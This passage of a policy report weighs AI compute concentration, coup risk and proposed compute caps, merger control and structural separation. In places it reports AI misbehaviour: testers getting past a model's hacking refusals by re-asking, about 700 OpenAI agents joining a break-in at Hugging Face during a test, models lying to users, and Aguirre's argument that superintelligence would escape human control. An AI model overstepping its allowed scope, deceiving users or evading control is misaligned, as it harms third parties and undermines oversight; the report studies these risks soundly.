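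None of these measures limits how many chips a company or state may hold. Forethought wants developers to disclose who uses their AI, for what purpose and with how much compute. It suggests that companies could require more people to approve projects that use a lot of compute, and that no small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether from better models or more chips. Forethought also favours "vertical disintegration", which resembles structural separation, and suggests supporting the compute supply chain in several countries. These last two ideas come closest to limiting concentration.

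A cap on companies' chips would miss some of the danger. A president who already commanded an obedient robot army could use it without a lead in compute. A cap would do more against exclusive access if it stopped one developer from pulling far ahead, rather than slowing all of them by the same proportion.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that a leader would struggle to remove some of them alone, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service without the supplier's consent. It adds that many leaders might attempt a coup only if it were easy, so making coups harder could deter them. Both replies are plausible, but the safeguards would still do little against someone determined who already controls the inspectors.

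### The case for a few large holders

Officials can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it permanently loses these options, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

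*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Computing costs would deter few attackers. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, one long attempt to break into a simulated corporate network cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

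The effect of adding holders depends on whether the others can stop one who causes harm. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 2% chance of letting it cause a disaster that nobody else can prevent. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 holders, it is about 64%. The 2% is invented, and smaller holders might have weaker models that are less likely to do serious harm. But more holders mean more risk whenever a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Other holders may be able to resist a coup, however, and in that case adding holders makes a coup less likely to succeed.

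Concentration can also allow a single failure to do widespread damage. If most armies, banks and power grids relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. Forethought similarly warns that military robots designed by a single developer's AI might share the same security holes.

More rivals could also mean a faster race. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* extends the point to much more powerful AI: companies or countries may have to use it or lose to competitors that do, and people may then find it hard to stay in control. A single national project could take its time, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft.

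Limiting compute to a few holders would not bring that benefit, though. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a handful of very large companies already racing one another. To end the race by concentrating compute, a country would have to merge its developers into one, which would create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. With no competitor at the same level, nobody outside the project could reliably check its models for hidden loyalties. Even then, the race with other countries might continue. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, and a rival state might see one huge American project as such an advance.

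### How long exclusive access lasts

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long leading developers keep a capability to themselves. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests, and AISI has compared models' hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of how well models understand photographs of half-assembled furniture.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
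|---|---|
| General capabilities since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released June 2026 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Attacks on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| Hacking, open models released January–September 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |

The main network test involved a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to break into.

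Open models may be more than four months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch's own figures are also consistent with a longer lag. Epoch puts the gap at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

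AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later test by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

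Developers that used more training compute have not kept their lead for long. Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with roughly 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 had scored 147 with roughly 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot needed much less compute to reach a similar score.

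Some of this catching up may depend on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far on hacking. A follower that learns this way can copy only what the leader lets the public use. Developers run new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release their strongest tools for hacking or weapons design. The measured lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a company could keep a capability secret.

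A short lag weakens both sides' arguments. Others would catch up with a would-be coup leader within months, and a government could rely on a few closed developers to contain a dangerous capability for only that long. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

Publishing models without spreading the chips could also help attackers a great deal while doing little to counterbalance the largest holders of computing power. At the speeds assumed above, a criminal group with 100 H100s could run 2,000 agents, which might be enough for a serious cyberattack, but a small country with the same chips could not counter a company running 35 million agents.

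### When nobody is in control

All these arguments assume that whoever runs a powerful AI system can control it. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) denies this for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He doubts that people could do all this with a system much faster and more capable than themselves, even if it meant well.

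Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than he does. While he sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. His staff cannot wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work without him, and he can lose control even if everyone is loyal. Jack Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). He works at Anthropic, so he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the case against building such AI systems, though Schneier and Sanders would probably regard his warning as marketing.

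If Aguirre is right, the first company or state to build superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". Who owned it would then matter much less than the total amount of compute running such systems. Dividing a fixed stock of chips among fifty companies would not reduce that total, and it might leave more companies able to build a system they could not control. Aguirre therefore proposes, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, to limit the computation itself, whoever performs it.

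According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI says it did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Aguirre claims that control is essentially unattainable, which goes well beyond a temporary failure of oversight. He allows that developers might achieve control if they could prove mathematically how a system would behave and then expanded its abilities gradually, though he thinks they would have to reverse most of their current priorities. Competition makes such patience harder, so the number of rivals could matter even if the owner's identity did not.

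Losing control of AI might also turn out less badly than Aguirre fears. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AI with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, as powerful agents often do with one another. This requires people to remain powerful enough that AI would lose a lot by fighting them. Aguirre expects people to lose that power as they hand over more of their decisions to AI.

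### Which assumptions decide the matter

How fast AI improves itself affects almost every argument about concentration. If the leader's automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as today while its nearest rival remained four months behind, that gap would contain 40 months of progress at the current speed, more than the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A lead that now gives its holder a somewhat better product could then provide weapons that nobody else understood. If progress continued at roughly today's rate, rivals and governments would have time to respond, and exclusive access would be much less dangerous.

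Compute could determine how large that acceleration is. If automated researchers mostly need chips for experiments, the firm or state with the most chips would pull ahead fastest, and limiting its chips would slow it down. A limit would do less if the researchers mostly find ways to get more from the chips they have, and nobody yet knows which will matter more.

It also matters whether institutions can stop a leader in time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very fast progress would require decisions much sooner than existing institutions can make them. But a government that noticed an AI company attempting a coup could still cut the power or send in the police, because data centres are easy to find and usually depend on a public electricity grid. This protection depends on human officers carrying out the orders, and it fails if the head of government is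 leading the coup. Moving the largest cluster from a company to a state would therefore remove an outside check unless courts, legislators and independent experts gained real access to the cluster.

The remaining uncertainty is how well people could defend themselves if a capability spread. Defenders who get a new hacking tool first can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. An artificial virus would be harder to stop, because vaccines take months to develop and distribute.

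Forethought recommends different access rules for different AI capabilities. Advice on political strategy would usually be public, since one side could gain a great advantage from having it alone. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important systems and more widely later. Weapons design would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it so that no single leader had sole control. This policy controls who may use a capability without limiting who owns chips, although outsiders would still need enough compute to use the models they received.

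## How would a hard cap on computing power work?

A hard cap would limit the computing power itself, whatever its purpose, unlike rules about access. No country has one. Most of the detailed proposals come from people who think nobody could control superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has sponsored two of the proposals, also wants to restrain the largest technology companies.

The proposals limit different things. Some cap the computation used in a single training run, measured in FLOP, or the speed at which a finished system may run, measured in FLOP/s. Others restrict how many chips anyone may keep in one place without inspection, or stop the construction of data centres. A company like OpenAI could hold as many chips as it could pay for under a cap on training runs, while a ban on construction would still let it train any model on the chips it already had.

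### Thresholds are not caps

Three existing laws use similar thresholds to impose safety duties, without limiting the size of a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of their duties, including publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

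The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would go further but would not set a cap. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers above that threshold would have to submit their systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day.

A computing threshold can become a cap if developers need permission for models above it. An agency that can refuse to approve a model can stop development at whatever size it chooses, and an agency with too few staff to review applications could have the same effect by accident.

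### Aguirre's two limits

In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes that every country hosting AI systems impose two caps. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report computing at or above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Governments could adjust the caps later.

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is not far above the largest training runs for which estimates exist. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic's Mythos was trained using under 200 megawatts for about two months. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the main stage of training took at most 4–7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap would therefore have allowed both models but left little room for larger successors.

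The speed limit is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as one system. On the assumptions used earlier for a 100-billion-parameter model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support about 10 million agents. OpenAI's chips could have run 35 million at the end of 2025, which would exceed the limit if they all counted as one system, but a system would hardly ever reach it if each customer's conversation counted separately. Aguirre uses "system" to mean connected models and software, which would presumably include agents that work together on a task. A developer near the limit would therefore have an incentive to say that its agents were not working together.

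Aguirre would enforce both limits partly through the chips. A chip could stop after a licensed amount of work until the regulator gave new permission, or it could connect only to chips on an approved list. Because so few companies make advanced chips, he thinks a handful of large firms would have to cooperate and everyone else would hardly notice.

Aguirre says a compute cap is a blunt tool that, unless set quite low, would probably fail to prevent dangerous AI short of superintelligence. He would therefore also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, with personal criminal liability in some cases. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but does only one task, would face lighter rules.

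### A cap below today's models

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

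This limit would prevent developers from retraining most of the models that people now use. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about six times the permitted amount of computation, and training GPT-5 took perhaps 64 times. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that researchers trained to match GPT-4o at political persuasion, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just under the limit, so training it would be allowed with monitoring. Companies could keep running existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, narrow activities such as self-driving cars.

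The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check the other's compliance. Other countries would join, or face export controls and then sanctions. If someone outside the agreement still tried to build superintelligence, its members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control. Scher and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for such an agreement.

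Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, suggest an even lower limit on unmonitored chips in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, roughly eight H100s, without international monitoring. They choose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would be safe. The limit would affect many university departments and small companies, which could keep using their chips only under monitoring.

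### Two bills in Congress

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre, including projects already under way. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, a site counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. A site of any size also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.

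Existing data centres could keep operating, but it is less clear whether their owners could replace worn-out chips with better ones, because that might count as upgrading. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build the same data centres abroad.

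The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. Any new data centre would also have to leave consumers' electricity bills unchanged, use union labour and have the surrounding community's consent. Congress has struggled to agree on much narrower AI laws, so the pause could last for many years.

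Sanders's other bill, with Representative Greg Casar, is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that people who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

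The sponsors have narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their first summary covered AI that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition might have included models already on sale. Their later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

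No developer can be sure before training whether a model will meet either description. The bill also includes a compute figure of 10²⁵ operations, which the summary omits. Officials could at least check planned training runs against that figure in advance.

Casar also wants to ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which current models lied to their users, so the deception criterion, read strictly, could cover products that millions of people use.

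Neither bill has come close to passing. The U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, followed the Senate version in June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action on the Senate bill between its referral to a committee in March and the end of August. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the superintelligence bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when the new, Democratic Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

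### How quickly a holder could reach each cap

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 917 H100 chips for every megawatt of capacity at the end of 2025. A 20-megawatt site with the same mix of chips would therefore hold the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s. Developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers, and an H100's peak speed with these is about 990 teraFLOP/s. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the site would perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in roughly 16 days. With 8-bit numbers, it would take about eight days because the chips' peak speed is twice as high.

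The same arithmetic gives these times for the other caps:

| Holding | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 10²⁵ FLOP (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| A 20-megawatt site | 38 hours | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 24 minutes | 4 hours | 17 days |

OpenAI could not really run one job across every chip it uses, so the bottom row shows only the scale of what it holds.

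A data centre just below 20 megawatts could therefore complete a run of 10²⁵ operations more than 20 times a year, and a one-megawatt site could complete one in less than a year. Officials enforcing the limit on training would have to watch many sites too small for the moratorium's power test. The moratorium's vaguer test, AI "at scale", might cover such sites. But the moratorium would restrict only building and upgrading, so a company could still train any model in an existing data centre.

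Using both limits would close some of these gaps. The training limit would restrict what companies did with the chips they had, and the moratorium would stop them from accumulating far more while they waited for the limit to end. Neither would restrict how many copies of an existing model a company could run.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. GPT-5's estimated training compute was 64 times MIRI's cap, so after six halvings somebody could train an equally good model within the cap. That would take about four years at the eight-month rate, or between two and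 a half and seven years across the plausible range.

Other estimates vary more widely. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, has suggested in what he called a quick analysis that developers catching up to an existing level of performance may need up to 60 times less compute each year. At that rate, the cap would hold for about a year. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 quickly and cheaply, which is consistent with a fast rate, though distillation may explain some of that.

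Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If everyone had to train small models, efficiency would therefore improve more slowly, and a low cap would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates imply.

Aguirre accepts that governments might have to lower his caps, or that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure. As chips improve, his limits would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single processors. Lower caps and better chips would both bring more businesses under the rules and give more people a reason to evade or oppose them.

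Scher and colleagues instead propose banning research on better training methods. Their treaty would have inspectors check that approved runs used only methods from a permitted list. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a new algorithm can start as an idea on a whiteboard, so the ban looks much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Without the ban, the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably lose most of its effect within a few years.

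### Training across many sites

A developer could also split a large training run among many small sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s, spread across three continents in groups of eight. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin, but no group was larger than Yudkowsky and Soares would allow.

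A cap on FLOP would still apply to such a run, because it counts the whole job wherever the chips are, but the run could be hard to detect. Low caps are much easier to evade this way than high ones. At the speeds assumed above, about 325 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Someone could divide them among 21 sites with no more than 16 chips each, for around $10 million. A run of 10²⁷ operations in the same time would need about 325,000 chips at more than 20,000 such sites, which nobody could plausibly hide.

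Slow internet connections make training across scattered sites less efficient, especially for larger models. Under the treaty, the developer would also have to obtain 325 chips while governments tracked every new chip and searched for the old ones. The limit of 16 makes sense only with that tracking, because on its own it would mainly force a developer who cheats to spread its chips across more locations.

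### Computing after training

A finished model can often do better if it runs for longer on each problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power, with no further training between the two results. A company that could not legally train a larger model could therefore improve its results by using more computing power to run the model it had, and the largest holders of computing power could do this the most.

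Aguirre's speed limit is meant to prevent this. A cap on training alone is not enough, and the boundary between training and inference has also blurred. Developers now have models write huge numbers of practice answers, check which ones are right and train on those. If regulators counted only the last step, a developer could classify most of the work as inference.

MIRI's treaty would let companies run existing models as much as they wanted in monitored facilities. That may be a sensible compromise if current models could not cause a catastrophe no matter how many copies were running. But it would offer little protection against an AI-enabled coup, where the danger comes partly from the number of copies.

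### Chips that pile up

If a cap stops companies from using their chips for large training runs but not from buying more, the capacity for such runs keeps growing. If the world's computing power kept tripling every year, it would be 27 times larger after three years. If OpenAI's share stayed the same, a run that would have taken its whole fleet four hours at the start would then take nine minutes. Lifting the cap could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of several years of gradual progress, leaving people less time to adapt.

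Companies might buy fewer chips under a cap because they would need less compute for research, but they would still need some to serve customers. Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap in small steps, if they still controlled the process. A cap that collapsed because a new government repealed it or one country left the treaty would release all the spare capacity at once.

The construction moratorium would do better here because it would slow the accumulation of chips. Researchers could still improve their algorithms, so some of the jump would remain.

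### What a cap would cost

ITIF, a technology policy think tank whose funders include large technology companies, called the superintelligence ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar agreed that AI has medical potential but replied that the bill would not pause all AI.

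The losses would depend heavily on the type of cap. A limit on training would leave companies free to use existing models, which many businesses have barely begun to do. The immediate cost would be modest but would grow every year as people missed out on better systems. Suppose those systems would have added one percentage point to growth in a $30 trillion economy. Each year of delay would then reduce output by about $300 billion a year until the economy caught up. Nobody knows the true figure, which could be much smaller, or much larger if AI sped up science as a whole.

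The moratorium would cost more at the start, because economic growth in the United States now depends heavily on AI investment. Anyone who rents chips would pay more as demand grew and supply did not. Households near planned data centres might pay less for electricity, which is part of the bill's purpose.

Supporters weigh these losses against the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power, so even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Their argument depends on the cap reducing that risk. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and limiting other countries' computing power is also difficult. Six months would not be worth a permanent loss of growth unless researchers used the time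 unusually well.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". Roll Call reports that some in the technology industry object to any compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect whether or not one had been reached.

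### Would a cap spread power or preserve the ranking?

A cap on the size of training runs would weaken one advantage of the largest holders of computing power, the ability to do larger runs than anyone else. A Chinese developer with 200 megawatts and chips as efficient as OpenAI's could reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations in a little over five months, and OpenAI could not legally do a larger run even with ten times as much computing power. The run would take longer on Chinese chips, which are less efficient. People who fear a single dominant company might welcome a smaller gap between developers, but those who want the United States to stay ahead of China would consider it a serious drawback.

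Final training runs use only a small part of the leading developers' compute. Under a cap on individual runs, companies with more chips could still run more experiments, serve more customers and have more agents working for them.

A cap below the computing power used to train existing models could protect the companies that made them. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI could keep running GPT-5, but a newcomer could not legally train a rival of the same size. Open-weight models would weaken this protection, because a newcomer could start from one. The best closed models would become more valuable the longer the cap lasted.

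The moratorium would preserve the ranking of owners most directly. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a response to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". Yet if nobody could build more, no new American company could challenge the five hyperscalers with data centres of its own, and the hyperscalers could charge more to rent out what they already had. OpenAI and Anthropic might still take a growing share of the existing chips by outbidding other customers. The bill would not take chips away from the largest owners, but it would stop them from getting larger, which has some value to people who fear where the present growth leads.

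None of these proposals limits the total compute that one company may hold. If such a cap had stopped developers from using more than 1 million H100e each at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had to give up about 1.5 million between them, while Meta and SpaceXAI would have lost nothing. OpenAI's share of the five developers' total would have fallen from 28% to 22%. Cutting every developer's compute by the same percentage would have left their shares unchanged.

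If the cap applied only to use, Google could still own as many chips as it liked. It could rent the chips that DeepMind gave up to other developers, or use them to run its recommender systems. A fixed cap would also soon be out of date. If fleets kept growing fourfold a year, SpaceXAI would pass 1 million within five months, and before long all five developers would be stuck at the same size. That would prevent any of them from pulling far ahead, but it would also stop a better company from outgrowing its rivals, which is how competition normally displaces a leader.

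## Could competition and utility law limit concentration?

Governments have used competition and utility law to break up oil and telephone companies, make railways carry everyone's freight and stop large banks from merging. Most of these laws restrict which companies a firm may buy, what other businesses it may run and how it may treat its customers, but would leave it free to own as many chips as it could pay for. A few also limit one company's share of a market.

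### The antimonopoly case

Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, make the fullest argument for using competition and utility law in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that depends on a model, which runs in a cloud, which runs on chips. A company that dominates one layer can overcharge businesses in the layers above, copy their products or favour its own business in those layers. Investors who expect this avoid startups that would compete with such a company in what they call its "kill zone".

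Narechania and Sitaraman also think concentration threatens security and democracy. An accident at one cloud company could shut down dozens of applications at once, and the owners of a few models could influence what the public hears. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research that wealthy Americans usually get their way when they disagree with the majority, a finding that other researchers dispute. That research is about wealth in general, and wealth also explained most of the AI industry's campaign spending in 2026 better than compute did.

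Antitrust lawsuits may not be enough, because courts usually act after the harm is done and consider one company at a time. The US Justice Department, for example, sued Google over its search business in October 2020, but a judge did not rule that Google had an illegal monopoly until August 2024. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Between the lawsuit and that decision, OpenAI's compute grew many times over.

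Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules set in advance, as they are for utilities. They reject the argument that AI is changing too fast to regulate. Models change every few months, but the industry's layers and the companies that dominate them change much more slowly. By the time regulators fully understood the industry, it could be strong enough to block regulation.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, recommends many of the same measures. In *Computational Power and AI*, the institute's guide to compute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) argue that cloud companies have a reason to promote ever larger models, because larger models bring in revenue for data centres the companies have already paid for.

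### Why the market tends to concentrate

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain how a few developers could dominate without any misconduct. They point to the fixed cost of training and the generality of the models. A single model can write software, answer legal questions and tutor students, so its developer can compete in many markets for little extra cost. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among developers but warned that the market could tip toward one of them. A developer slightly ahead would attract more users, learn from their data and earn more to spend on its next model, until nobody else could afford to catch up.

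Some economists call AI a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, such as a city's water supply. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The theory relies partly on models being expensive to train but cheap to use. Yet OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models, so serving more customers takes many more chips. Fixed costs still favour large developers, but less than they would if each answer cost almost nothing.

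### Merger control

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, so the authorities can act before the harm occurs. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The FTC feared that Nvidia would restrict competitors' access to those designs. The companies abandoned the deal two months later. Amazon and Google both use Arm's designs in processors for their own data centres, so the acquisition would have made them even more dependent on Nvidia.

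But merger control hardly affects how companies accumulate compute. Google built up the equivalent of 5 million H100s mostly by designing and buying chips and building data centres. US law generally exempts ordinary purchases of goods from merger notification, however large. Regulators could use merger control to stop Microsoft and Amazon from combining, but not to stop either company from doubling its stock of chips next year.

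### Investments tied to cloud contracts

Cloud companies have also invested in developers that then rent chips from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud. The investor gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its shares. A smaller cloud company with cheaper chips could lose the developer's business because it doesn't have $4 billion to invest.

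In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The investors received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and varying degrees of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute, make it costly for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give cloud companies confidential information about developers they compete with. The staff wrote the report under the FTC's power to study industries and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

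The Clayton Act can apply to a minority stake. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had violated Section 7 of the act by owning 23% of General Motors, because the shares helped it win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabric. A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer and sells it compute is in a similar position, but the authorities would have to prove that the stake was likely to harm competition.

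Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, examined all three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

The shortage of chips has since loosened some of these ties. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new cloud business first. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The deal let OpenAI choose other suppliers, but it did little to reduce the advantage of very large cloud companies.

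*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, from the AI Now Institute, calls for closer scrutiny of partnerships in which cloud companies invest in AI developers. Banning these partnerships completely would probably hurt newcomers most. Anthropic now has tens of billions of dollars in revenue to spend on chips, but a new developer with no revenue may depend on a cloud company's investment. Developers could still get that investment if governments banned only exclusive contracts and requirements to spend a minimum amount on the investor's cloud.

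### Separating chips, cloud and models

Structural separation goes back at least to the Hepburn Act of 1906. Some American railways owned coal mines and could give their own coal better service than competitors' coal. The act barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced or had an interest in. In 1909, however, the Supreme Court interpreted it to allow a railway to carry coal from a separate company whose shares it owned. A law that separated cloud companies from AI models would leave the same gap if it allowed Amazon and Google to keep their stakes in Anthropic.

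Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. They think this would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring fair treatment, because an inspector would only have to check whether a company is in a forbidden business. Vipra and Myers West would also separate cloud companies from chip design, and Nvidia's chips from CUDA, the software that most developers use to program them.

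Separating cloud companies from chip design could backfire. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and both companies developed them for their own data centres. An independent TPU company might sell to everyone, or it might struggle without Google's guaranteed orders. Narechania and Sitaraman see possible benefits in designing chips and cloud infrastructure together, and would let companies keep doing both for now.

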